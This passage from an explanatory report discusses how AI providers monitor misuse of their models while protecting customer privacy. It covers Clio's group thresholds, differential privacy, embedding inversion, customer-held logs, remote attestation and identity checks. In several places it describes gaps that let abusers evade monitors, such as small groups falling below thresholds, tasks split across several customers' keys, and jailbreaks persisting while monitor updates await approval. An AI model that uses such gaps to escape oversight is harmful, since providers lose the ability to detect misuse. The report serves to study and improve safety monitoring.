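The minimum group size protects the privacy of someone with an unusual medical problem, but it also hides a rare offender. If the minimum were 50 accounts, a group of 12 people planning an attack would not appear in the results. A reseller with 5,000 fake accounts would meet the minimum, because the system counts accounts, not people. Anthropic also ran Clio under different rules for safety investigations, with results restricted to authorised staff. Anthropic excluded trusted organisations with zero-retention agreements, so Clio couldn't find abuse covered by those agreements.

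The privacy of the summaries also depends on the model that writes them, which may leave out a person's name but include a job title and town that identify the person. *Urania* (Liu et al., 2025) addressed this by adding differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee, to a similar system.

### Hiding one customer in a count

Differential privacy limits how much any one person's data can change a published result. Let D and D′ be two sets of records that differ in only one customer. A method M satisfies the definition if, for every possible set of results S,

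Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the guarantee. If ε is 0.5, including a customer's data can make any result at most e^0.5 (about 1.65) times as likely.

Suppose a provider wants to publish how many customer accounts ran a certain jailbreak, and the true number is 412. It can add random noise from a Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε = 2, which typically changes the count by two or three. The published figure might be 409 or 415, which is accurate enough for most purposes. But if only one customer ran the jailbreak, the noise would make the result indistinguishable from zero.

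Differential privacy hides any single customer's contribution, so a provider can use it to publish totals but not to decide whom to ban. Repeated publication weakens the privacy guarantee. If a provider publishes a new count every week with ε = 0.5, the combined ε can reach 26 after a year, which makes the guarantee almost meaningless.

### Can someone turn embeddings back into text?

Storing text as embeddings, which are lists of numbers, does not guarantee privacy, because the original words can be recovered. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris et al., 2023) describes a program that guesses a text, computes the guess's embedding, compares it with the stored one, and corrects the guess. After repeating this several times, the program recovered 92% of 32-token passages exactly.

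The method requires access to the model that made the embeddings. Longer texts are harder to recover, but 32 tokens is enough for a name and a diagnosis. A provider should protect stored embeddings as carefully as the original text, and delete them on the same schedule unless it has a good reason to keep them longer.

A provider could delete the individual embeddings and keep only the cluster centres, which reveal less about any one conversation because each is an average over many. But Brown and colleagues' stateful monitor couldn't work with centres alone, because its second model had to read the most suspicious requests in each cluster.

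### Leaving the data with the customer

Both systems announced in 2026 let customers store their own text while the provider's software looks for misuse. With Private Safety Processing, the customer gets the full alert, and OpenAI learns only its category and severity, which it can use to decide whether to act. A customer who disagrees can choose to show OpenAI the text.

Anthropic's version analyses a moving window of recent traffic for signs of cyber or biological misuse and stolen credentials. The flags go directly to the customer, whose staff can investigate them. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* quotes Munish Kumar Sharma, head of information security at Wells Fargo: "We keep custody of our data while Anthropic operates the detection."

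This arrangement works particularly well for stolen keys, because the customer is the victim and has good reason to act on a flag. The customer also knows which experiments or product launches could explain a jump in usage.

Giving the customer control of the evidence works badly if the customer is the abuser. The platform for virologists would have been unlikely to investigate a warning about its own users. The provider therefore has to check customers before giving them this control, and it needs to receive at least some alerts itself. OpenAI receives a category and severity for every identified risk. Anthropic's announcement gives much less detail about what Anthropic learns when a customer ignores a flag.

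Separate storage also makes it harder to find an attack that spans several customers. If an attacker splits one task across five companies' keys, a monitor has to compare text or embeddings from all five stores to detect it. Neither company explains in its announcement how its system does this without moving data out of the customers' control.

The customer may also hold the encryption key. According to Anthropic's *Customer-managed encryption keys*, a customer can see how Anthropic uses the key and withdraw access to it. Withdrawing access could make stored evidence unreadable, so a provider needs a rule for that case, such as suspending access to its strongest models.

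Customers also pay their cloud company for the storage and for moving data in and out. Under Anthropic's system, they can't submit new batches of requests or use Anthropic's hosted service for running agents.

### Proving what the monitor does

A customer who lets a provider's software read its text has to trust that the software sends back only what the provider promised. Confidential computing can provide some evidence:

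1. A processor sets aside encrypted memory that even the machine's operator can't read.
2. It loads the monitor there and computes a hash of the software.
3. It signs the hash with a secret key that the manufacturer built into the chip.
4. The customer compares the hash with that of an approved version, and only then releases the key that decrypts the text.
5. The monitor reads the text inside the protected memory and sends out an alert if necessary.

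Steps 2 to 4 are called remote attestation. They prove which software is running but not that it is safe, so somebody the customer trusts has to inspect the code. If each alert contains only one of 20 categories and one of five severity levels, there are 100 possible alerts. Each one carries less than seven bits of information, far too little to copy out a document, though a monitor built to leak data could reveal more by sending many alerts.

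*Improving Safety with Privacy*, by Tetali, who leads the OpenAI team that builds this kind of infrastructure, lists unsolved problems including appeals, incidents and software updates. Updates are a particular problem for stopping persistent jailbreaks. Sangfor can retrain its monitor in 16 to 24 hours, but each new version has a new hash. If a customer takes a week to approve the new version, the jailbreak keeps working there for another week.

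### Checking identity instead of reading more

A provider that knows who its customers are may not need to read as much of what they write. Verified customers give up anonymity, and in return the provider can give them more freedom or store less of their text. Anthropic can require an identity check when it finds signs of resale or use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail the check.

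The argument for this is strongest in biology, where it's often impossible to tell from the text what someone intends. Two of the researchers in Anthropic's report used Claude to study or redesign toxins, work that could lead to painkillers or weapons. The classifier let most of it through by design. Anthropic now believes it can offer such abilities safely only through programmes for trusted users, because a classifier can't block the harmful uses without also blocking the beneficial ones.

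Identity checks also make account pools more expensive. When OpenAI introduced verification for some of its API models in 2025, one identity document could verify only one organisation every 90 days. Verifying a pool of 5,000 organisations within 90 days would therefore take 5,000 documents. Operators can buy documents or pay people to lend theirs, but this costs far more than creating another email address.

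The checks exclude people who have done nothing wrong. Refugees may lack an accepted document, and a journalist or dissident may not be able to risk linking their name to an account. Others have valid documents that the system handles badly, which appears to have happened to the customers who complained about bans after verification. Large companies have less trouble because they can negotiate with an account manager.

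Customers who prove their identity don't always get more privacy in return. The engineer who complained about Anthropic's exemption programme for security work objected to having to submit a document and also accept data retention. A provider might need both for its most dangerous capabilities, but then the identity check further reduces customers' privacy instead of protecting it.

Verification also does little about stolen keys, because a thief who copies a verified owner's key gets the same access as the owner. A verified biologist's key could be worth more to a thief than an ordinary one, so the provider still has to watch its usage for signs that someone else is using it.
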